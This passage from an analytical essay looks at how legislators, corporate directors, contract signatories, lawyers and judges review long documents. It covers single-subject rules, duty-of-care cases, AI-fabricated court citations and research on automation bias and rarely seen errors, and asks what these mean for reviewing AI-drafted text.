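Another approach is to forbid omnibus bills or divide the vote on them. Most US state constitutions, 43 by the usual count, limit a bill to a single subject, but Congress has no such rule.

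Michael Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) distinguishes logrolls from riders, which these rules tend to treat alike. In a logroll, several minorities combine their separate projects into a package that a majority prefers to nothing. A rider is a clause that a majority would reject on its own, but that passes because it is attached to a popular bill. Gilbert argues that courts should strike down riders and leave logrolls alone. The payout clause looks like a clear rider, given the 426–0 vote to repeal it. The AI clause looks like one too, although the final Senate tally makes the case seem stronger than it was. The museums were closer to harmless, because a majority probably supported them on their own.

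Judges have trouble applying single-subject rules because almost any two measures share a subject if one describes it broadly enough. Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka's *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010) examines how much judges' politics affects these rulings. It covers appellate judges' votes in five states from 1997 to 2006 on ballot initiatives, which many states hold to the same rule. In states that enforced the rule strictly, judges upheld 83% of initiatives when their party affiliation suggested they would like the policy and 42% when it suggested they wouldn't. Party made little difference in states with lenient courts, where the rule also had little effect. Judges may treat legislatures differently, but the word "subject" is just as vague when the rule applies to bills.

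The single-subject rule also works slowly, and only if somebody sues. In the final minutes of its 2024 session, Minnesota's legislature passed a bill of about 1,400 pages that covered taxes, transportation, health care and many other subjects. It included a ban on binary triggers, which fire one shot when the shooter pulls the trigger and another on release. A gun owners' group challenged the ban, and in 2025 a trial judge struck it down for violating the rule but left the rest of the bill in force.

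Canada's House of Commons can vote separately on parts of a bill without splitting the bill itself. In 2012 the Conservative government passed a budget bill of more than 400 pages that amended dozens of laws, including major environmental ones. Opposition members forced more than 150 votes over about 22 hours, but the government's majority defeated every amendment. In 2017 the House, by then under a Liberal majority, gave its Speaker the power to split the vote on a bill whose parts have no common element. The rule exempts bills whose main purpose is to carry out the budget, so a government can avoid a separate vote on a measure by announcing it in the budget first.

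The Speaker used the power on a budget bill that autumn, and the Liberal majority passed it anyway. The result was similar in the US House in December 2020, when it split the 5,593-page bill into two votes so that members could oppose some of the spending. Both halves passed easily, by 327–85 and 359–53. Separate votes help when a majority dislikes one part and is free to vote against it, but Canadian governments with a majority can usually count on their members' votes on every part.

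Members also have to know that a part deserves its own vote. In 2018, a year after the Commons adopted the new rule, a Canadian budget bill of more than 500 pages changed the Criminal Code to let companies accused of corruption avoid trial by negotiating a settlement. The change attracted little attention until the following year, when Canada's former attorney general said that the prime minister's office had pressed her to arrange such a settlement for SNC-Lavalin, an engineering company.

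## What the law expects directors, signatories and legislators to have read

A member of Congress who votes for an unread bill risks awkward questions from constituents, but shareholders can sue directors, courts can fine lawyers, and a business that signs a bad contract is bound by it. These consequences raise a serious objection to the premise that institutions approve whatever they have no time to check. If the penalties for not reading are severe enough, approvers will find the time, hire help or refuse to sign. Whether that works depends on what courts require people to read and on who bears the loss when they haven't read it.

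### The merger signed at the opera

The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case about directors who approved an agreement without reading it. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, which mainly leased railcars. In September 1980 he suggested that Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist, buy the company for $55 a share, when it was trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had tested whether the company's cash flow could repay the loans needed to buy it at that price, not what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days.

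Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on a Saturday and told almost nobody what it was about. He spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study, but they approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it. In October the board approved amendments it had not seen. Two days later Pritzker's side delivered a text that differed considerably from what Van Gorkom had described, and he signed it.

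The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent, partly because they had not read the agreement. They also knew too little about the company's value and did not press the chief financial officer, who would have told them that his figures were rough and weren't a valuation. The court did not set a rule that every director must read a merger agreement.

Directors may rely on other people instead of reading a document themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law makes them "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen outside experts. Van Gorkom's talk didn't qualify because he hadn't read the agreement he was describing. The court wrote that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". In practice, the directors lost this defense because nobody they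 relied on had read the agreement.

The directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* settled for $23.5 million, nearly all of it covered by insurance and the Pritzkers. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, this is the only case in which Delaware courts held disinterested directors liable for damages for breaching the duty of care. Directors' insurance premiums soared, and the Delaware legislature responded by letting companies adopt charter provisions that remove such damages. These provisions are now standard, and according to the casebook, a Delaware court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today. Shareholders can still sue over disloyalty or bad faith, but a director who was merely too busy to read the documents faces little financial risk.

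Delaware has also relaxed its rules on how complete a merger agreement must be when a board approves it. In 2024 a judge let a shareholder pursue a claim that Activision Blizzard's board had broken the law by approving the company's sale to Microsoft on an incomplete draft, which lacked the disclosure schedules and other items. She read the statute as requiring at least an essentially complete agreement. Within months the legislature amended the law so that a board can approve an agreement in "substantially final form", without the schedules.

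### Directors who blamed the size of the board pack

Australian courts have come closer to imposing a duty to read. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), heard in the Federal Court of Australia, the companies regulator sued the directors of Centro, a property group. They had approved annual accounts that classified about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. Management and the outside auditors had also missed the errors.

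In their defence, the directors pointed to the volume of their papers. One debt figure that ASIC relied on was on two pages of a board pack of more than 1,180, and an expert witness said the whole group's financial statements for the year came to over 3,000 pages. Reading them at 30 pages an hour would take 100 hours. Justice John Middleton rejected this defence, writing that "a board can control the information it receives" and that directors who received a huge amount might need to take more time.

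He limited that answer to financial statements and accepted that volume might excuse a director for not reading less significant documents. The duty he described covers reports that the law requires each director to approve. His reasoning depends on directors comparing the accounts with what they already know. The directors knew about the debts and guarantees, or should have, so this comparison would have exposed the problem. Someone who summarizes the accounts for them can't make it without knowing the same things.

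The consequences were mild. According to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*, the chief executive paid a $30,000 penalty and the chief financial officer was banned from managing companies for two years. The six non-executive directors, who sat on the board but didn't run the company, received only declarations and a share of the costs. Declarations are still embarrassing, though, and the court declared that the chairman had "failed to properly read, understand and give sufficient attention to" the reports.

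Fifteen years later, the same court heard the same defense when ASIC sued the board of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over its handling of money-laundering risks. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the directors' argument that nobody could expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived minutes beforehand. According to a summary on Mondaq, Justice Michael Lee quoted Middleton's remark about controlling information and said it appeared "to have fallen on deaf ears". The summary puts board packs like Star's at 300 to 700 pages.

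A&O Shearman's *ASIC v. Bekier* quotes Lee as writing that "no rational person can evaluate all this material meaningfully in the time available". He acknowledged that directors therefore read what looks central, skim the rest and trust that management would have flagged anything alarming. He told boards to make management shorten the papers, but dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the chief executive and the general counsel had failed to pass on the risks, and that some of the relevant information was in appendices or understated in reports. The directors were entitled to rely on those two executives unless something should have warned them not to.

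An Australian director can't plead that the board pack was too long, but can plead reliance on the people who wrote it. For a director who missed something on page 600, pleading reliance often has the same effect. In the Star Entertainment case, the penalties fell on the executives, whom the court disqualified from managing companies and ordered to pay 45% of ASIC's costs, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*.

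### Relying on an AI summary

A director who has one evening to read a 120,000-word merger agreement may well ask a chatbot to summarize it. Whether section 141(e) would protect that director depends on how the summary reached the board.

The statute looks unlikely to protect a director who made the summary alone. It covers information "presented to the corporation" by its officers, employees or committees, or by "any other person" the director reasonably believes to be an expert. Lawyers writing on Mondaq argue that an AI system isn't a person who can exercise professional judgment, so directors have to rely on the people who use and check it. A California lawyer writing on JD Supra raises the same doubt about California's statute, which also lists the people directors may rely on.

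If the general counsel's staff made the summary with AI and the general counsel presented it, it is an officer's report and the wording of the statute covers it. But a general counsel who has checked neither the agreement nor the summary is in much the same position as Van Gorkom, who described a document he hadn't read. Delaware protects reliance that is systematic and informed, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI summaries leave things out and get things wrong, so somebody has to compare the summary with the agreement, which takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

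A director might instead argue that the software vendor is the expert, but this seems weak because the vendor sold a tool and never gave an opinion on this agreement. The argument does have some support, since a company is legally a person and the board may have chosen the vendor with care. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) treats the reach of the statute as an open question, and no Delaware court appears to have settled it.

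Whether section 141(e) protects a director matters less than the amount of commentary suggests, because a director who falls outside it isn't automatically liable. Shareholders would still have to prove gross negligence, and even then the company's charter would usually rule out damages.

In Australia, Lee said there was "nothing inherently objectionable" about directors using AI on their papers, but that it "cannot displace judgment". Lawyers have read his remarks differently. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) warns that a director who relies only on an AI summary runs a significant risk of liability. Holding Redlich, another Australian firm, thinks directors may have to use AI if they can't otherwise digest their papers in time. Both readings are possible because the case wasn't decided on the use of AI. Lee also said that directors should receive papers they can digest without AI,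 which puts the burden back on management.

### Signatories

Under the "duty to read" in contract law, people who sign a contract are generally bound by its terms whether or not they read them. Failing to read is not itself punished. Courts make exceptions, for example where one side lied about the contents or buried an outrageous clause in a standard form. The rule exists so that the other party can rely on a signature. Without it, anyone could escape a bad bargain by claiming not to have read the contract.

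Under this rule, people who don't read bear all the consequences. But liability alone doesn't make people read, since consumers are liable under their contracts and still don't read them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Economists had hoped that a minority of careful readers would be enough to keep sellers honest, but one or two in a thousand is probably too few for a seller to notice.

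Most shoppers are being sensible. Reading is worthwhile roughly when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the text contains a bad clause, q is the chance that reading it leads to a better outcome, L is the loss the reader would otherwise bear and c is the cost of reading. Suppose a license runs to 2,000 words. Reading it takes more than eight minutes, which costs about $2.80 if the shopper's time is worth $20 an hour. If one license in a thousand has a clause that would cost the shopper $500, and reading always avoids it, the expected gain is 50 cents.

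Lawmakers often respond to unfair contract terms by requiring companies to display them more prominently or give people more time with them. In *The Myth of the 'Opportunity to Read' in Contract Law* (2009), University of Chicago law professor Omri Ben-Shahar argued that this does little because people still won't read the terms, and that substitutes for reading, such as ratings or rules about what the terms may contain, would help them more. He was writing about consumers, but legislatures' waiting periods rest on a similar hope that more time will lead to more reading. In a legislature, though, reporters and interest groups can read a bill even if members don't.

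Every term in the inequality changes for negotiated business contracts. In a $690 million sale like Trans Union's, $12,600 of lawyers' time pays for itself if it has a one-in-500 chance of saving 1% of the price. The parties can also change terms they don't like, which a software buyer can't, and each side's lawyers risk a malpractice claim if they miss something. The software study therefore doesn't show that merger agreements go unread.

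Mistakes get through even in contracts that well-paid lawyers have negotiated. ASB, an investment fund, formed a series of property ventures with a firm called Scion. They agreed that ASB would get its capital back before Scion received its bonus. A lawyer for ASB reversed the order when drafting the clause, and nobody on ASB's side caught the mistake. An executive at Scion noticed and said nothing, and lawyers copied the clause into later agreements. Delaware's courts corrected the contracts, and in 2013 the state's Supreme Court held that ASB's failure to read them properly did not bar this remedy.

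That remedy would be harder to get for a clause that a model invented. ASB could show what the two sides had agreed before anyone drafted the text. If nobody discussed a clause before a chatbot wrote it, a court has no earlier agreement to restore, and the signatory is left with the clause as written.

Boilerplate can survive for years after lawyers have a reason to check it. Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013) traces a clause in government bonds that promises the bonds will rank equally with the borrower's other debts. In 2000 a creditor of Peru persuaded a Belgian court that the clause could stop Peru from paying other bondholders unless it also paid that creditor. Most lawyers kept using the clause in new bonds, and Gulati and Scott found that few of those they interviewed could explain what it was for. US courts later applied a similar reading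 to Argentina, which defaulted in 2014 because the courts barred it from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid those who had refused its debt restructuring. Everyone had money at stake, but each lawyer copied a form that everyone else was using and could reasonably assume that somebody had checked it.

### Lawyers and judges

Lawyers have the clearest duty to check, because they vouch for the law in a federal filing when they sign it. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so the threat of punishment should work on lawyers if it works on anyone.

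The first famous failure was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking any of them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Lawyers and litigants kept filing material fabricated by AI after courts began punishing it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material, which had passed 500 entries by late 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. The database covers only fabrications that a judge noticed and wrote about. Still, 500 is very few compared with the many millions of documents people file in court each year, and most lawyers probably do check their citations. Punishment hasn't stopped the practice, but the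 database can't show how many more cases there would be without punishment.

At least one judge has concluded that fines don't work well enough. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm over invented citations in a prison case, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. One had used ChatGPT, and the others had put their names to the filings without checking the citations. Manasco reasoned that there would be fewer earlier cases to cite if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers.

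False citations can also get past the judge. In May 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge overseeing part of a California insurance dispute, admitted that a brief with invented authorities had nearly persuaded him. He discovered the problem when he looked up the decisions to learn more, and he ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. Weeks later, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce-related order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, which the trial judge had signed. The false citations were discovered because the wife appealed.

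Two federal judges withdrew their own rulings that summer. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in an opinion with made-up quotations and misdescribed cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in an order that named the wrong parties and quoted words that weren't in the statute. Lawyers in each case pointed out the errors.

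Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation, and they replied in October 2025. An intern used ChatGPT for research on Neals's opinion, against his chambers' policy, and a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft Wingate's order. Both judges said the drafts went onto the public docket before the usual checks. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft, with printed copies of the cases attached. The judges' explanation is plausible, so the usual checks might have caught the errors. But each document took effect with the judge's authority, and the errors surfaced only because a party had a reason to check.

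Neither judge faced a penalty. US judges are immune from damages for their rulings, so the pressure on them comes from appeals, discipline and embarrassment.

### Legislators

No federal law requires members of Congress to read a bill before voting on it. The Constitution protects them from lawsuits over their votes, and courts don't strike down a statute because its supporters didn't understand it. Under Supreme Court precedent, courts uphold an ordinary economic law if it has any conceivable rational basis, even one that no legislator had in mind.

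Courts won't even check that both houses passed the same words. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), importers used the congressional journals to argue that the version of a tariff law the President signed left out a section both houses had passed. The Supreme Court held that once the Speaker of the House and the President of the Senate have signed the official copy, known as the enrolled bill, courts can't use the journals to challenge it. The Court reasoned that judges owe respect to an equal branch of government that has vouched for the text, and that no one could rely on any statute if a litigant could reopen its passage years later.

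Courts still apply the rule. In 2005 the Senate passed a budget bill that had Medicare pay rent on certain medical equipment for 13 months. A clerk mistakenly wrote 36 months in the copy sent to the House, which passed that version. Another clerk changed the number back to 13, and the President signed the bill in February 2006. The difference was worth about $2 billion. Several people sued because the two houses had voted on different texts, but the courts applied *Marshall Field* and left the law in force.

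The doctrine is defensible, because a court that asked which members had read what would be supervising the legislature. But it means that the penalties in this area apply to people who approve private documents and not to those who approve laws. An unread clause can hurt a legislator only politically, and q, the chance that reading changes anything, is small for a member who can only vote yes or no on a thousand pages. The inequality therefore favors not reading, even for a conscientious member, though millions of people may bear the loss.

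Some campaigners want to change this with a Read the Bills Act, which would require members to swear that they had read a bill, or heard it read, before voting for it. The foreclosure affidavits suggest that members would mostly sign such an oath without reading the bill.

### Reading or records of reading

Liability works best when the person who fails to read bears the loss and can act on what they find. This is true of a company buying another company. It is much less true of the buyer's directors, because the company and its shareholders bear most of the loss, while charters and insurance protect the directors.

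When people do face liability, they often protect themselves by putting more in writing. Lee thought this was one reason board packs are so long. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, describes his view that a pack officially informs the board and unofficially shields the people who prepared it from criticism. An executive who includes everything can later say that the board was told. The threat of liability then makes packs longer, and directors check a smaller share of the pages.

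A judge can't observe whether a director read a document, so the lawyers argue over minutes, questions and the length of the meeting. Trans Union's directors did badly on all of these. After that case, a careful company had good reason to hold a longer meeting, hire a bank and record the discussion. These steps do some good even when nobody reads the agreement. A bank's analysis, for example, might have exposed the problem with the $55 price. According to A&O Shearman, sparse minutes helped Star's directors because ASIC couldn't prove what they had known. But the firm calls that a precarious defense and advises directors to leave a record showing that they thought about the risks.

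AI makes such a record much easier to produce. Sharry and colleagues list sensible uses of AI for boards, including writing targeted questions before a meeting and drafting the minutes afterward. A diligent director could use both to prepare better. But a board whose members hadn't opened the pack could use them too, and the minutes would still show them asking good questions about it.

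## Why checkers miss errors in text that is mostly right

A director can read a merger agreement and still miss the clause that matters. The fourth premise of the argument that review will collapse is that aids to review don't close the gap because people defer to them, so a reviewer with good software will mostly accept whatever it produces. Researchers have tested versions of this claim since the 1990s, with mixed results. They don't seem to have tested it on people approving AI-drafted bills or merger agreements, so the evidence comes from other tasks, some fairly close to legal review.

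### Why people accept a machine's mistake

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Complacency has more to do with attention: people who monitor a system that has always worked tend to look at it less and less. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments up to then and traced both problems to how people divide their attention. Complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do at the same time, as nearly every legislator and director does. Experts were prone to both problems, and simple practice or instructions didn't prevent them.

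Reviewers can miss errors even when their trust in a tool is justified. Suppose a tool is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes ten minutes. Checking everything then takes almost 17 hours for every error found, and unless that error is serious, the reviewer is right to skip most of the checks. A missed error is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer trusted the tool too much. A better test is whether people do worse with the tool than they would alone.

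In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft and respond when certain gauges changed. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer that prompted them to respond, and it was usually right. When the computer gave no prompt for a change, those students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. Failing to respond in this way is an error of omission. Students also often followed the computer's wrong instructions even though the gauges showed otherwise, which is an error of commission.

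*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) applies the same two terms to text written by AI. A director who believes a chatbot's wrong summary of a clause makes an error of commission. If the chatbot lists 20 risky clauses out of 900 and the director never looks at the other 880, any problem the director misses there is an error of omission. Omission is probably the bigger danger in long documents, because people given a list of risky clauses may feel they can skip the rest.

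### The experiment with 2,784 people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 people as evidence of automation bias. The original study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), is less clear-cut than this suggests. The researchers paid people on an online platform to check greenhouse gas figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a number that an AI had supposedly read from it, and participants marked the number right or wrong. The researchers had chosen the numbers themselves to control the errors.

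Half of the participants had to supply the correct number whenever they marked one wrong. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through, which is the result people usually quote, but they also rejected fewer correct numbers. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics showed no difference.

The extra work made people more reluctant to object, but it did not clearly make them worse at telling correct from incorrect. That reluctance still matters in a legislature, where a member who dislikes a clause often has to draft a replacement.

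Participants who were skeptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. This doesn't show that skeptics should check AI drafts, because four of the seven numbers that counted toward the results were wrong, and suspicion helps when more than half of the items are wrong. If one clause in a hundred has an error, the same suspicion would mostly produce objections to sound clauses.

Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one, but it is more informative about which errors are hard to catch. Participants caught 82% of numbers with a slip such as a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Checking one correct number required similar understanding, and 79% of participants marked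 it wrong. People who were deferring to the AI would have accepted it, so at least some of the trouble was that they didn't understand the question. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, which fits that explanation, though the bonus was only £0.75.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said that misleading summaries and misread cases were harder to detect than obviously wrong citations. One described research tools that give a reasonable-sounding answer about Missouri's insanity defense but cite a case that doesn't support it. An invented case is easier to catch because a reviewer can look it up and find that it doesn't exist.

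Software that removes the easy errors first also makes reviewers look worse than they are, because their catch rate can fall even as the documents improve. Suppose a draft has eight easy errors and two that require understanding. At the rates in the emissions experiment, a reader catches 7.2 of the ten on average and leaves 2.8. If software removes the eight easy ones first, the reader catches only 31% of the remaining two, but the final text has 1.4 errors instead of 2.8.

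### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side without a trial. These default judgments are common when companies buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Only 6% of people sued over debts in Los Angeles County respond. The court's attorneys are supposed to check each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen requirements, such as that the debt isn't too old and that the company can prove it owns the debt. The files average 55 pages, and Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that these attorneys have about four minutes per case.

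The team sampled 92 requests for default judgment and found that six had defects that should have blocked the judgment entirely. The court rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the team examined, so its measured ability to tell defective requests from sound ones was zero. Six cases is a small number, though, and a court that normally caught a third of such defects would still miss all six about 9% of the time.

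The researchers then asked 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training, to review cases like these. Half of them had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It recommended whether the case met each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. The software also searched the file for each quotation and discarded any it couldn't find, so the students didn't need to check whether a quoted passage existed.

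Averaged over seven requirements, students working alone were right about 88% of the time and students with the assistant about 94%. Those with the assistant also took 25.9% less time on each requirement. The table shows discrimination for each type of defect, calculated from the results. Each group made 204 case reviews.

| Type of defect | Defective cases | Discrimination, unaided | Discrimination, with assistant |
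|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Company should correct its filing | 44 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The first row is based on only 11 defective cases. Unaided students rejected eight of them and aided students rejected nine, and that one extra case accounts for half of the improvement. The other half came from aided students wrongly rejecting fewer sound cases. In the second row, the number caught rose from 11 to 17 out of 18.

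The students did defer to the assistant sometimes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the benefit of its correct advice was larger than this loss. To see why deference needn't be a disaster, let a be the share of questions the tool gets right, r the users' accuracy on those questions and w their accuracy on the rest. Then

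accuracy with the tool = a × r + (1 − a) × w

The assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements. A student who copied every recommendation would have w = 0 and r = 1 and would also score about 93%, compared with 88% for students working alone. So the inference in premise 4, that an aid can't help because people defer to it, is wrong. Even a user who defers completely does better with an aid that is more accurate than they are.

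Complete deference also makes the review only as good as the software, and every court with the same tool makes the same mistakes. A debt buyer that worked out what the tool overlooks could exploit that gap in thousands of cases. The assistant checks a fixed list of requirements, so it would not flag a problem that nobody put on the list.

The test was easier than the real job in some ways, since the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have four minutes and no standard checklist. The students were also new to the work, so experienced staff might use the assistant better or need it less. Spending 25.9% less time per requirement would let the same people check about 35% more cases. That would help an overworked court, but the gain is small compared with how fast AI can produce text.

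### Experts doing their own jobs

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed experiments in which AI helped people analyze data. They reported that nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the studies that found it recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts unrealistic tasks. When experts did something close to their real work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

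The counts are slightly unreliable because one study appears twice in the list of nine and the breakdown adds up to ten, but the pattern is still clear enough to take seriously. The reviewers suggest that online workers accept what they see on the screen because they want to finish quickly and have no stake in the outcome.

Experts can give up a correct judgment because a machine disagrees. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells on slides, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of the assessments, bad advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

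The largest test with judges found no obvious harm. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges an assistant called JudgeGPT, which draws on the country's statutes and case law. Where a typical share of a district's judges had the tool and training designed for it, courts resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly. These results are reassuring about speed but are weaker evidence about errors, because a mistake leads to an appeal only if the losing party notices it and can afford to fight it.

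If staff who draft with AI learn the subject less deeply, as Politico's sources feared, they may also review the drafts badly. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomized trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota. One group used AI to write a memo on the law, then answered questions and applied the law to facts without AI. According to the headline, their reasoning didn't suffer. This is some evidence against the fear, but a single exercise can't show what happens to a staffer who drafts with AI for three years.

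Approvers are somewhere between the online workers and the experts. A tax lawyer reading the tax clauses of a merger agreement is doing familiar work and has something to lose. A House member with an evening to consider 1,000 pages lacks expertise on most of them, has many other things to do and bears few of the consequences of a mistake. The findings on experts are therefore a reasonable guide to how specialists review the sections delegated to them, while the findings on bored online workers may better describe how approvers read the text themselves.

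### Rare errors

A reviewer who doesn't defer to anybody can still miss errors because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). They had people search cluttered images of objects for tools. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images had one, 16% when one image in ten did, and about 30% when one in a hundred did.

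Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people could see the tools as well as before, but had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and needed more evidence before saying "yes". They therefore raised fewer false alarms too, much as participants in the emissions experiment did when objecting became more work.

Some psychologists thought people missed rare targets more often than common ones mainly because they pressed buttons carelessly. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people change an answer they had just given, most of the extra misses disappeared (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 2007). But in 2009 Wolfe and colleagues reported that people still often missed rare weapons in simulated luggage scans, even when they could correct their answers. Being able to correct an answer seems to help less when the search is harder.

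Expertise doesn't protect checkers much from missing rare errors. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

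It is unclear how well these numbers carry over to legal text. A cancer is visible in the image, at least in principle, but a clause that conflicts with another 300 pages away looks normal. However, a lawyer can stop and look things up, while the people in these experiments made quick decisions about one image after another. The direction of the effect probably carries over, because a reader who has found nothing wrong in 400 clauses has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

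### When better drafts beat weaker checking

A better model leaves fewer errors in a draft, which is the reason to use one, but the low-prevalence effect makes each remaining error harder to catch. The following figures are only illustrative, since the 7% and 30% come from visual search.

| Draft | Clauses | Errors | Share missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1,000 | 50 | 7% | 3.5 |
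| Careful | 1,000 | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Careful, ten times as long | 10,000 | 50 | 30% | 15 |

When the two drafts are the same length, the careful one ends up worse than the careless one only if the reader misses more than 70% of its five errors. This supports the objection that better drafts need less checking, at least when the errors are accidental.

The careful draft loses its advantage if it grows long enough. It leaves 1.5 errors per 1,000 clauses, so at about 2,300 clauses, 2.3 times the length of the careless draft, it leaves as many errors. This calculation is a little unfair to the careful draft, because the 7% miss rate used for the careless draft applies when half of the items are bad, and only one in 20 of its clauses has an error. Wolfe's searchers missed 16% when one item in ten was bad. At that rate the careless draft would leave eight errors, and the careful draft could grow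 more than fivefold before it left as many. Longer documents also leave less time for each clause, which reduces how much the careful draft can grow before it loses its advantage.

If the text will be ten times as long whoever writes it, careful drafts are clearly better, because 10,000 careless clauses would start with 500 errors. The problem arises only because AI both improves drafts and increases the amount of text to review. Bills and contracts with a fixed purpose might not get much longer, so AI drafting could reduce the number of errors that survive in them, even if reviewers become less alert.

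### A clause that someone inserted on purpose

A better model doesn't keep out a clause that somebody wants in the text. If a lobbyist asks for an exception that benefits one client, the model will draft it correctly, with the right cross-references and in the same style as the surrounding text. The reader misses that clause 7% of the time in a careless draft and 30% of the time in a careful one, so improving the rest of the draft makes the clause more than four times as likely to get through.

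The temptation to try grows even faster. Suppose success is worth G to the person who inserts the clause, getting caught costs C, and m is the chance that the reader misses it. Trying pays when

m × G > (1 − m) × C

When m is 7%, an attempt is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 13 times the loss from getting caught. When m is 30%, the gain needs to be only 2.3 times the loss. Getting caught rarely does politicians much harm, as the senators' payout clause showed, so many more attempts would be worthwhile at 30%.

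This argument has two weaknesses. First, a careless draft might hide the clause better, because the reader is busy with bad cross-references and ambiguous definitions. Radiologists who have found one abnormality are known to be more likely to miss another. Second, deliberate clauses don't seem rare to readers who expect tricks, such as a lawyer who reads the other side's draft of a merger agreement and assumes that some of the changes are hostile. The effect should be strongest where reviewers think everyone is on the same side, such as when a committee's staff read their own chair's bill or a judge reads an unopposed order.

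### What makes people check better

The best evidence is for making checks easier. In the Los Angeles study, the assistant helped most where students had to hunt for facts across many pages. Students with it made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed when the original lender gave up on the debt, and 47% fewer on the date of the last payment. It barely raised overall accuracy on comparing the amounts in two documents, where students already knew where to look, although they caught more of the defects. Students with the assistant also made 44% fewer errors in judging whether the company could show an unbroken chain of ownership of the debt, but that difference could be due to chance. It came entirely from rejecting fewer sound cases, since both groups missed half of the six defects.

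The results on searching for facts are encouraging for tools that find every use of a defined term or every clause that refers to Section 9.4, because the reader can confirm the result quickly. Tools that assess whether an indemnity clause is reasonable are less promising, because checking the assessment takes the reader about as long as making it.

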